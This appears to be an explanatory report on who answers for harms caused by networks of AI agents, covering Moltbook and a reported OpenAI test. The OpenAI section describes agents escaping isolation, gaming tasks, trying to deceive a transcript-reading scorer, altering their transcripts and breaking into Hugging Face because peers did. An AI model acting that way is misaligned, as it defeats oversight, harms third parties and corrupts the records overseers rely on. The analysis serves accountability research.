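# Accountability gaps in networks of interacting AI agents

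## What it takes to be accountable for an agent network

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to act towards a goal over several steps. An agent network is a set of agents whose outputs affect what the others do. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and set prices. As more companies do so, their agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. When a network harms someone, it can be hard to tell which person or company should answer for the harm, partly for the technical reason that records may be missing or scattered, and partly because the word "responsible" covers several different relations between a party and an outcome.

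### Agents and the ways they interact

Many of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The harness, the software around the model, turns the model's outputs into actions such as editing a file or placing an order, and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts and observes the outcome. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. Because of it, whoever starts the agent chooses a goal but leaves many of the steps to the agent, although the harness can hold certain actions until a person approves them. Many copies of one design can run at once, and each running copy counts as an agent with its own working context.

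Agents form a network through any channel that lets one affect another. The simplest is a direct message. In a delegation chain, one agent passes a task to another, which may pass it on again. Some coding tools already work this way, with a lead agent starting worker agents for parts of a job. On a message board such as Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, an agent may act on a post whose author it has never dealt with. In a market, agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. For example, a seller's agent lowers a price, a competitor's agent detects the change and responds, and the first agent reacts in turn.

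One agent's error can spread to others through a shared file. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event while working in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Asked to look up the list, another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

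Companies do not always know that they have joined a network. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. But a business may put an agent on its website to serve human customers, and a customer may send an agent instead. The business's agent is then dealing with an agent that the business neither tested nor controls.

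### The people and companies behind them

Four kinds of party can be involved with an agent. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to use, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Where agents interact on a shared message board or marketplace, a platform operator runs it. One bank might fill all four roles for agents that it builds and runs internally. In other cases the roles are split. For example, a model developer supplies a software firm, which builds a customer-service agent, and a retailer deploys that agent on a site where a shopper's own agent complains about a parcel. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but once agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

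In a single-owner network, one organisation controls all the agents. It can set every agent's permissions, keep the records together, test the whole system before release and shut it down. In a multi-owner network, many organisations each control their own agents. Some of these networks have common rules, as an online marketplace does for its sellers. Others run on the open internet, where nobody has authority over all the participants. In both cases, each company's records cover only its own part of the network unless the participants have agreed to combine them, and a company whose agent has placed an order or handed over data cannot undo that alone.

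Who owns the agents and which agent caused an outcome are separate questions. In a single-owner network, it is clear which organisation has to explain an outcome, even if its engineers cannot work out which of a thousand agents caused it. In a multi-owner network, several companies may blame one another even when good records show exactly what each agent did.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the weakest sense, being responsible for something just means causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breakdown, though nobody is judging the gasket. People can also be responsible in only this sense. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet on a bus and later marry because a third passenger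 left the seat between them empty. The third passenger helped to cause the marriage but owes nobody an account of it.

Deserving blame for a harm takes more than having had the power to prevent it. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) describes two driverless cars, one red and one blue, approaching a junction. Each can stop or go forward, and if both go forward they crash. Neither car alone can guarantee that both get across safely, but either could have prevented the crash by stopping, and in that sense both are responsible for it. Whether either is blameworthy depends on what it knew. If the red car could not judge the blue car's speed, it may have had no way of knowing that going forward would end in a collision.

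A party can also be responsible in the sense of owing an explanation. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a board or a customer with a contract. This duty often comes with a position and does not depend on having caused the outcome. For example, a ward manager may owe a family an explanation for a mistake that a nurse made on the manager's day off.

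Delegating a task does not remove the duty to answer for it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that a party who accepts a task answers for failing at it, while the party who delegated it may still have to answer for choosing an unsuitable delegate. On this view, a chain of delegation adds to the explanations that the parties owe.

A party can owe compensation without being to blame. A shop may have to refund the buyer of a broken kettle even if the defect arose in the factory and nobody at the shop could have spotted it. An injured party may also want something other than money. Cranefield and Oren list other remedies from the literature on public services: putting the failed service right, sanctioning those at fault, and changing procedures so that the failure does not recur.

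The definition of accountability that best fits agent networks is an obligation to explain an outcome to others and to face consequences for it. Liability is narrower, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for a harm. Agents can help explain outcomes, and Cranefield and Oren want designers to build agents that can explain their actions and demand explanations from others. It is harder to impose consequences on software. Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, and they want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent.

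### Three conditions for blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds three conditions in most accounts of when it is fair to blame someone. The person's actions must have helped cause the outcome, they must have known or been able to consider what might follow, and they must have been free to act otherwise. When a machine acts for someone, the third condition depends largely on control, meaning whether that person could have directed, corrected or stopped the machine. Most philosophers do not think that present computer systems can themselves bear moral responsibility, so in a network these conditions apply to the people and organisations behind the agents.

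Causal contribution was hard to establish in computing long before there were AI agents. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak investigation of earlier reports all played a part, and any one of them might have been harmless without the rest. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute that it is difficult to determine who was responsible for what. A network makes this harder by adding many agents to the people involved. Sometimes the only problem is a missing record, which better logging would fix. But logging does not fix what Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation", where the record is complete but contains no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

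Each agent in a delegation chain has only part of the information about a task. The agent that delegates the work has authority over the whole task but can see little of how the agents below it reason, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes. An agent further down controls its own step but lacks the wider context. A person who reads the output of either therefore gets incomplete information. Even less is visible between companies, because a firm normally can't inspect another firm's agents.

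Ignorance is a limited excuse, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the early worms, or self-copying programs, onto the internet and saw it spread far faster than he had expected. It was debatable at the time whether he had been negligent. Nobody could offer the same excuse today, and deployers of agents will likewise find it harder to plead surprise as failures become familiar. A second limit is that a party that cannot see what others are doing may still know of a safe course. In the formal version of the two-car case, neither car can tell certain situations apart, yet Yazdanpanah and colleagues judge both blameworthy, because stopping would have avoided the crash whichever situation the car was in.

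Control can fail even when someone knows what is wrong and has the authority and time to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has authority to spend $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation that lasts several days, a manager realises that the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so the correction never reaches it and it closes the deal above the new limit.

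More often, reviewers lack time. Agents act faster than people can review them, and reviewers who face a stream of approval requests begin to approve them by reflex. Blaming such a reviewer would create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator absorbs the liability for a failure they could not have prevented. It may be better to hold accountable whoever decided how many requests one reviewer should handle.

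### What an accountability gap is

An accountability gap is a harm for which someone should answer, but either no one can be made to or no one fairly can be. A barn fire started by lightning is not an accountability gap, because no one should answer for it. The two kinds of gap need different remedies. If the owner of a harmful agent is anonymous, someone may well deserve blame and owe money, and a reliable way to link agents to their principals would do much to close the gap. If every party acted sensibly given what it could know, identifying them all would not settle who is to blame.

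The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that as people lose direct control of complex machines, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what the machines do. Philosophers still dispute whether such gaps are real. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the gap into four, which *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability concerns blame, the two forms of accountability concern explanations, and active responsibility concerns the duty to prevent future harm. The list has no separate entry for compensation, which may be what the victim needs most.

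Blame, explanation and compensation, three of the four meanings of "responsible", can each leave a gap. The fourth, causation, cannot do so by itself, but uncertainty about causes often leaves gaps in the other three. One gap can be closed while another stays open. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that corporate law can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity, rather than its individual employees. A victim can therefore be compensated even if it is still unclear whether any one person deserves blame.

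Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the problem with AI agents to three causes: no single actor controls every link in the chain, agents act too fast for human oversight, and existing legal and ethical norms do not fit the way agents fail. They write that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's". But they also insist that people chose the permissions, training and deployment behind whatever a machine appears to decide. Together, these claims describe a situation in which there are many people to question but no working procedure for questioning them. That gap is serious, but it is different from a case where nobody could fairly be asked to answer for the harm.

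### The hospital's delivery

A small invented example illustrates these distinctions together. Freight is a plausible setting because operators including DHL and Ryder already use HappyRobot's agents to negotiate rates and book loads, although in mid-2026 those agents still dealt mostly with human carriers.

Suppose several shops use agents to arrange deliveries through the same carrier, whose own agent schedules the lorries. Each shop's agent requests priority space for 3 pallets. These agents belong to different companies, and none can see the others' requests. If the priority requests total 7 pallets or more, the carrier's agent drops a hospital's delivery to make room. One morning they do, and the hospital's supplies stay in the warehouse.

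Nobody asked for the hospital's delivery to be displaced. No shop's request was large enough to displace it alone, and no shop could have known how much space the others wanted. The carrier's agent received every request, but perhaps no person at the carrier looked at the total before the lorry left. Someone may have written the rule that displaced the delivery, or the agent may have arrived at it while following a broader instruction to fill the lorries. The companies that built the agents may never have heard of the hospital.

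The hospital wants to know why its supplies did not arrive, and it wants someone to bear the cost. Should it turn to the carrier, the shops, the developers, or several of them? Does whoever owes it an explanation also owe it money or deserve blame?

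## Two disputed networks: Moltbook and the Hugging Face break-in

The hospital and its carrier are fictional, but two real networks raised similar questions in 2026 about who had done what. On Moltbook, agents belonging to thousands of people posted about consciousness, religion and the end of human rule, though people still dispute how much of this was the agents' own work. At OpenAI, agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents clearly carried out the break-in, but it is harder to establish why.

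### How an agent came to post on Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a kind of Reddit for agents. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people could only watch. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that many owners used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the owner's computer, with access to files and messaging apps. Owners told their agents to join the site, typically after giving them a few personality traits.

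*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how OpenClaw woke each agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent read what was new, posted, commented or did nothing, and then went dormant until the next "heartbeat". A file of instructions from Moltbook suggested topics, such as life as an agent or a task the agent had recently helped its owner with. An agent could also reply immediately when another agent mentioned it, and its owner could tell it what to post at any time. Readers of the site could not tell whether a post was prompted by the timer, a mention or the owner.

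Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered, and by 31 January they were producing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some announced a religion with crustacean symbols, and others declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk saw Moltbook as the "very early stages of the singularity". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Huamani that the models behind the agents had learned from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post something on Moltbook would produce a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. If he is right, agents could have written the strangest posts without anyone suggesting the subject and without planning to act on them.

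### Registered agents and human owners

By 5 February, Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz inspected its database and found only about 17,000 human owners, or more than 90 agents per owner. That average means little, because Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. Most registered agents seem never to have posted or commented. Li collected every public post up to 10 February, along with a sample of the comments, and found 55,932 authors.

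Wiz's findings make it hard to accept that no human users take part in the interaction on Moltbook. Nagli obtained credentials that would have let him, or anyone with moderate technical skill, pose as any agent on the site, and he could also edit existing posts. Moltbook fixed these flaws with his help, but he said there was still no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Some research took the site's description of itself at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and states that no human users take part.

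An agent's name on a post was therefore weak evidence that the agent had written it, and even weaker evidence that its owner had wanted it written. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Huamani that the site probably held a mixture of text by people, text by AI, and text by AI on topics chosen by people. According to Li, Stewart also traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never appeared on Moltbook.

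### Separating people from timers

Li tried to sort the accounts by how regularly they posted. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, but one prompted by a person may post at any hour. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between successive posts divided by their mean. It is low for even spacing and high for bursts. For example, two accounts may both average four hours between posts, but one with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours scores well above 1.

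Li classed accounts below 0.5 as self-running, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. The study has two versions, dated five days apart, and their results differ considerably.

| | Version of 7 February | Version of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents that wrote them or commented | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
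| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Self-running | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The change comes partly from the longer period and partly from new rules, since the later version also ignores the timing of comments. In both versions, most agents posted too rarely to classify, so the percentages describe only the busier accounts and depend heavily on the method.

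Posting rhythm also does not reliably show who chose the content. If an owner writes "promote my cryptocurrency" into an agent's settings and leaves the timer running, the account will look self-running. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes every night may look as if someone is prompting it by hand. Li looked for independent support for the method in what accounts posted and who owned them. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to belong to owners with no followers on X, and their posts scored higher for signs of human direction, such as promotion. Neither pattern held in the second version, which left a shutdown of the site as the main evidence for the method.

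### The shutdown as a natural experiment

The security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. When it returned on 3 February, every agent's login had expired and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment because owners who were actively prompting their agents would notice the outage and reconnect quickly, while owners who had left their agents running on a timer might take days. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, the rhythm test classified 87.7% as human-influenced, compared with 36.9% overall.

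The difference is large, but the outage could have produced some of it. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times in a row, then stops for 44 hours and resumes, its score jumps from 0 to about 1.5, which puts it in the human-influenced group although nobody prompted it. This long gap would appear for every account that posted before the outage and returned right after it, but not for new accounts. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the data but mentions no correction for the outage.

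The later version puts the self-running share at 47.9% for 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. It explains the rise by saying that agents on timers needed no reconnecting, but elsewhere it says that they all did. The six-hour and four-day percentages could both be correct because they cover different periods, but the two statements about reconnecting contradict each other. The length of the outage is also uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are about 68 hours apart, and the 44-hour figure fits only if the site went down a day later, on 1 February, as the introduction says.

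Li worked quickly, relied heavily on AI tools, and warned that errors might remain. The shutdown result makes it plausible that attentive owners returned first, but it does not show that they wrote, or even chose, 87.7% of what appeared.

### Four busy accounts and six famous themes

People's involvement is easier to see in the comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected by 5 February, or 32.4%, and nearly all of those with a usable date were posted that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. In the later version, Li is less sure that it was one person, because the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, but still describes a coordinated operation. Very regular timing is evidence of human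 control here, the opposite of what it indicates in the rhythm test. The 32.4% may overstate the four accounts' share of all comments on the site. Li later put the total at 3.86 million comments over fourteen days, of which the study had collected 11.6%.

Li also looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines. The earliest posts on consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency came from human-influenced accounts, and the earliest anti-human post came from a mixed one. For the other two themes, secret languages and talk of "my human", the first account to post had posted too little to classify. No theme began with a clearly self-running account, but this is limited evidence because so few accounts were self-running. At the later version's rate of 15.3%, four accounts picked at random would include no self-running one about half the time.

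The later version also classifies the anti-human theme as human-seeded, because the theme's share of posts fell from 0.43% before the breach to 0.06% after the restart. But talk of "my human", a phrase that Moltbook's own instructions encouraged, also fell, by about three-quarters, so a theme could evidently decline after the restart without having depended on people typing prompts.

### How quickly human influence faded

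When a person starts a conversation among agents, their responsibility for what other agents say further down the thread depends partly on how long their influence lasts. Li measured how the features of posts changed with each level of reply and fitted an exponential decay curve, in which influence falls by a fixed fraction at each level. In the first version, influence halved every 0.65 levels, leaving about a third after one reply and about an eighth after two.

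This figure, however, was based mainly on length. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the average length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two levels down. In threads started by self-running accounts, it fell from 113 words to 22. Since both kinds shrank alike, the figure may show only that replies are shorter than posts. The later version, using 267 threads, gives separate half-lives of 0.58 levels for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for self-running ones. The self-running threads averaged 67 words in the opening post, 68 in the first reply and then 38, which does not fit steady decay well. In any case, a short reply can still follow its prompt closely.

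Long exchanges were rare on Moltbook. Of all comments, 93.8% replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first agent's posts in only about 1% of cases.

### An OpenAI test with impossible tasks

Agents in the second network exchanged far more while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the agents' messages and about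 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done.

Some of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw cannot yield the flag in 30 to 40% of the target programs. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. The instructions still told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

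OpenAI had already had trouble with agents communicating. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages and left messages for one another there. Heavy use by agents brought the store down on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, switched to a clean copy of the store, and approved a restart on 7 July. It then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

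OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but they all used the same store and could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the store to post a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. For the test, OpenAI had switched off that model's safeguards against hacking.

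### From cheating to a break-in

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

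This work had a partial hierarchy. On 9 July a new agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and began dividing up the research. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others, forming delegation chains that no person had set up. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to a half. The coordinator's share of assignments also fell, from about 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

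That attack grew out of the agents' search for information about the scorer. They were searching Hugging Face for records of similar tests. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that someone had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next morning another discovery gave the agents access to private data, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon they could run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

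The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

### The agents' stated reasons

The transcripts included the reasoning these models write out before they act. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

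| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

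The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and written reasoning is not a complete record of what produced an action. Still, a few labelling errors are unlikely to explain the scorer's lead. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them so they can replace it.

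Despite the hierarchy, three-quarters of these agents gave no sign of joining because another agent had assigned them the work. A post about a promising discovery seems to have been enough. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own task, and some expected it to help others. In related projects, agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, sometimes after others had pressed them to. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this explanation.

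In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

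### What the investigation left out

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, which is the largest omission for accountability. Wijk and colleagues describe in detail what the agents did, but do not judge whether people at OpenAI should have foreseen it after the events of June and early July.

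OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they note it. They admit that they considered while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings. The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, and the investigators relied on AI to read most of the material.

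### Many owners and one

Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of owners, and the site had no way to identify who wrote each post. Even someone who correctly guessed that a person was behind a post would have found only one of those owners, who might have had nothing to do with the replies.

The break-in came from a single-owner network. OpenAI launched all the agents, chose their tasks, ran the store they communicated through and kept the transcripts. It had not told them to attack anyone, but Hugging Face does not have to work out whose agents they were.

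## Automated coordination or autonomous AI

In early February 2026 Petar Radanliev, who works on AI and cybersecurity at the University of Oxford, told the BBC that it was misleading to say the agents on Moltbook were acting of their own accord. "What we are observing is automated coordination, not self-directed decision-making," he said, a remark that eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026) repeated. Graphic Online's *What is the 'social media network for AI' Moltbook?* carries the rest of his statement, in which he worried less about conscious machines than about large numbers of agents interacting when nobody clearly governs them, answers for them or can verify what they do. That concern could be valid even if the agents were making their own decisions.

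Others thought Moltbook was something new. Bill Lees, who runs the cryptocurrency firm BitGo, said "we're in the singularity", the hypothetical point at which technology surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, though FOX 21's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook* reports that he later called it a "dumpster fire". News stories described the agents as organising themselves. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the excitement reminded one researcher of an earlier scare over bots that had supposedly built a secret language. David Holtz of Columbia Business School saw only "6,000 bots yelling into the void and repeating themselves".

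None of these remarks included a way to tell who was right. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed one in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, an essay he wrote after the site's first weekend. He looked for causes and effects outside the site, setting aside whether the agents were conscious or meant what they wrote. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency project, the test is whether the project exists and whether the agent is more likely to complain when the work goes badly. If agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether their owners' work is held up one day a week.

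His verdict was "not too real yet". The agents were good at starting things but bad at continuing them, and a strike planned for 1 March had three participants. One of the few real effects he found was that at least one agent seemed to have earned a dollar's worth of cryptocurrency by reviewing and promoting a product.

By this standard the Hugging Face break-in was real. But it is not possible to tell from an effect alone who chose it. For example, the four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments changed the site a great deal, and they were probably running somebody's script.

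### What "autonomous" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. In the weakest sense, a system is autonomous if it works without live human direction. This includes a dishwasher as well as an agent that wakes on Moltbook's timer while its owner sleeps. A system has more autonomy if it chooses the means to a goal that someone else set, as a coding agent does when it decides which files to change, and more still if it chooses some of its goals. The line between means and goals is blurred, because a large task contains many smaller goals that whoever assigned it never considered.

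Philosophers also use "autonomous" in a much more demanding sense. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law, which means it acts on principles it could accept for everyone, whatever its orders or desires. An agent that recognises that an attack is outside its task but joins because its peers have joined is unlikely to qualify. The OpenAI agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out seems closer, but its refusal may only reflect training that people designed.

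Radanliev's "self-directed decision-making" could mean choosing means, choosing goals or governing oneself in Kant's sense, and he might be right about one and wrong about another. For accountability, the most useful sense of autonomy falls between simple automation, such as a dishwasher's, and Kantian self-government. AI is autonomous in this sense if it settles some of its goals or plans without a person choosing them. Coordination is automated if the instructions and rules people gave the agents are enough to explain their joint behaviour. Neither definition requires anyone to decide whether the agents are conscious.

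### Did a person prompt it?

The most common test of autonomy is to look for a person behind the behaviour. A commentary from WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, applied this test to Moltbook. People register the agents and direct them to post about certain subjects. AI writes the words, but on this view the post is not autonomous, because the agent would not have had the idea without human urging.

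The test works well at the extremes. If an owner typed "start a religion", the religion was the owner's idea, and if nobody mentioned religion, the idea came from somewhere else. Most prompts probably fall in between. Alexander searched social media for people who had disclosed what they told their agents and found four cases, most of them some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". An agent that founds a religion because its owner told it to go viral is following an instruction, but the owner did not choose religion. Four cases is a small sample, and owners who had scripted their agents closely had reason not to disclose it.

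Researchers who cannot see the prompts have to infer them. Li did so from posting times, but had no set of posts known to come from a person or from an agent acting alone, so the method's error rate is unknown. Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate a timer by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. Even a correct result shows only that a person was involved. That person might have been manipulating the site, testing an agent or making a joke.

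People also influence agents without prompting them. About 2.5% of Moltbook's posts closely matched the topics in the site's own instructions, so those posts originated partly with the platform operator. Developers have a deeper influence through training. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluator whose staff helped investigate the break-in, wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. If removing examples of teamwork stopped agents from joining one another's projects, the company's training choices would partly explain the attack, even though nobody had asked for it.

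The origin test fails most clearly when people apply it too strictly. Every agent has been prompted at some point, so if any human urging ruled out autonomy, no agent could be autonomous, and neither could any employee. If a manager tells a salesman to raise revenue and the salesman then bribes a customer, the salesman acted on an instruction but also chose the bribe.

### Would it act differently if the consequences changed?

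In computer science, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow, but it is not an agent because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, with a 0.70 probability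 of winning. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned of the change will start going left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will keep doing so.

The mouse has to know about the change, which makes the test harder to apply to machines. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the policy stays fixed after training unless the system is retrained.

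Agents built on language models are hard to classify. The model's internal settings are usually fixed while it works, but it can behave differently after reading that circumstances have changed. An investigator could call this adaptation, as when a person adapts to news, or a single fixed policy that already covers how to respond to such news. The definition does not clearly favour either description, so how these agents are classified depends partly on where the investigator draws the boundary.

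The agents in the break-in look adaptive. They could produce correct flags within hours, yet they spent days trying to deceive a scorer they expected to read their transcripts. If someone had credibly told them that OpenAI was not running that check, agents that only wanted to pass should have stopped and submitted their flags, while any that had joined because their peers were doing so might have continued. The investigators could not run this test because they had only the record of what happened. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity on 12 July partly to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer. That would be adaptation, but many agents' runs had also ended by then, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified.

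*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that individual agents on Moltbook showed strong inertia and responded very little to the agents they interacted with. This is evidence against joint planning, but it does not settle whether each agent was pursuing a goal independently. An agent told to go viral might ignore other agents completely and still change its style if the site began to reward dull posts. Researchers could test for this by reversing the site's ranking of posts, telling the agents, and seeing which ones adjusted.

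Kenton and colleagues' procedure has two further problems when applied to networks. First, it identifies agents by what they are trying to achieve, so it merges separate agents that share exactly the same goal. In one of their examples, it treats a person and the robot assisting them as one agent. It might also count hundreds of agents all trying to fool one scorer as a single agent because they share a goal, which would not show whether a network can be an agent. Second, the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure can label that decision's effects as decisions.

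Even a clear pass on this test gives little evidence of who set the agent's goal. An agent that adapts skilfully to get its owner the cheapest flight passes, and so does one that invented its goal.

### Does the group do more than its members?

Some researchers have used information theory to try to measure whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Information theory measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that two agents each vote yes or no at random, and an alarm sounds if their votes differ. Knowing one vote doesn't help you predict the alarm, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty, so together they provide one bit of information. Synergy is information that is available only from the parts together. If instead the second agent copies the first and the alarm sounds whenever they vote yes, either vote alone predicts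 the alarm perfectly, so the information is redundant and there is no synergy.

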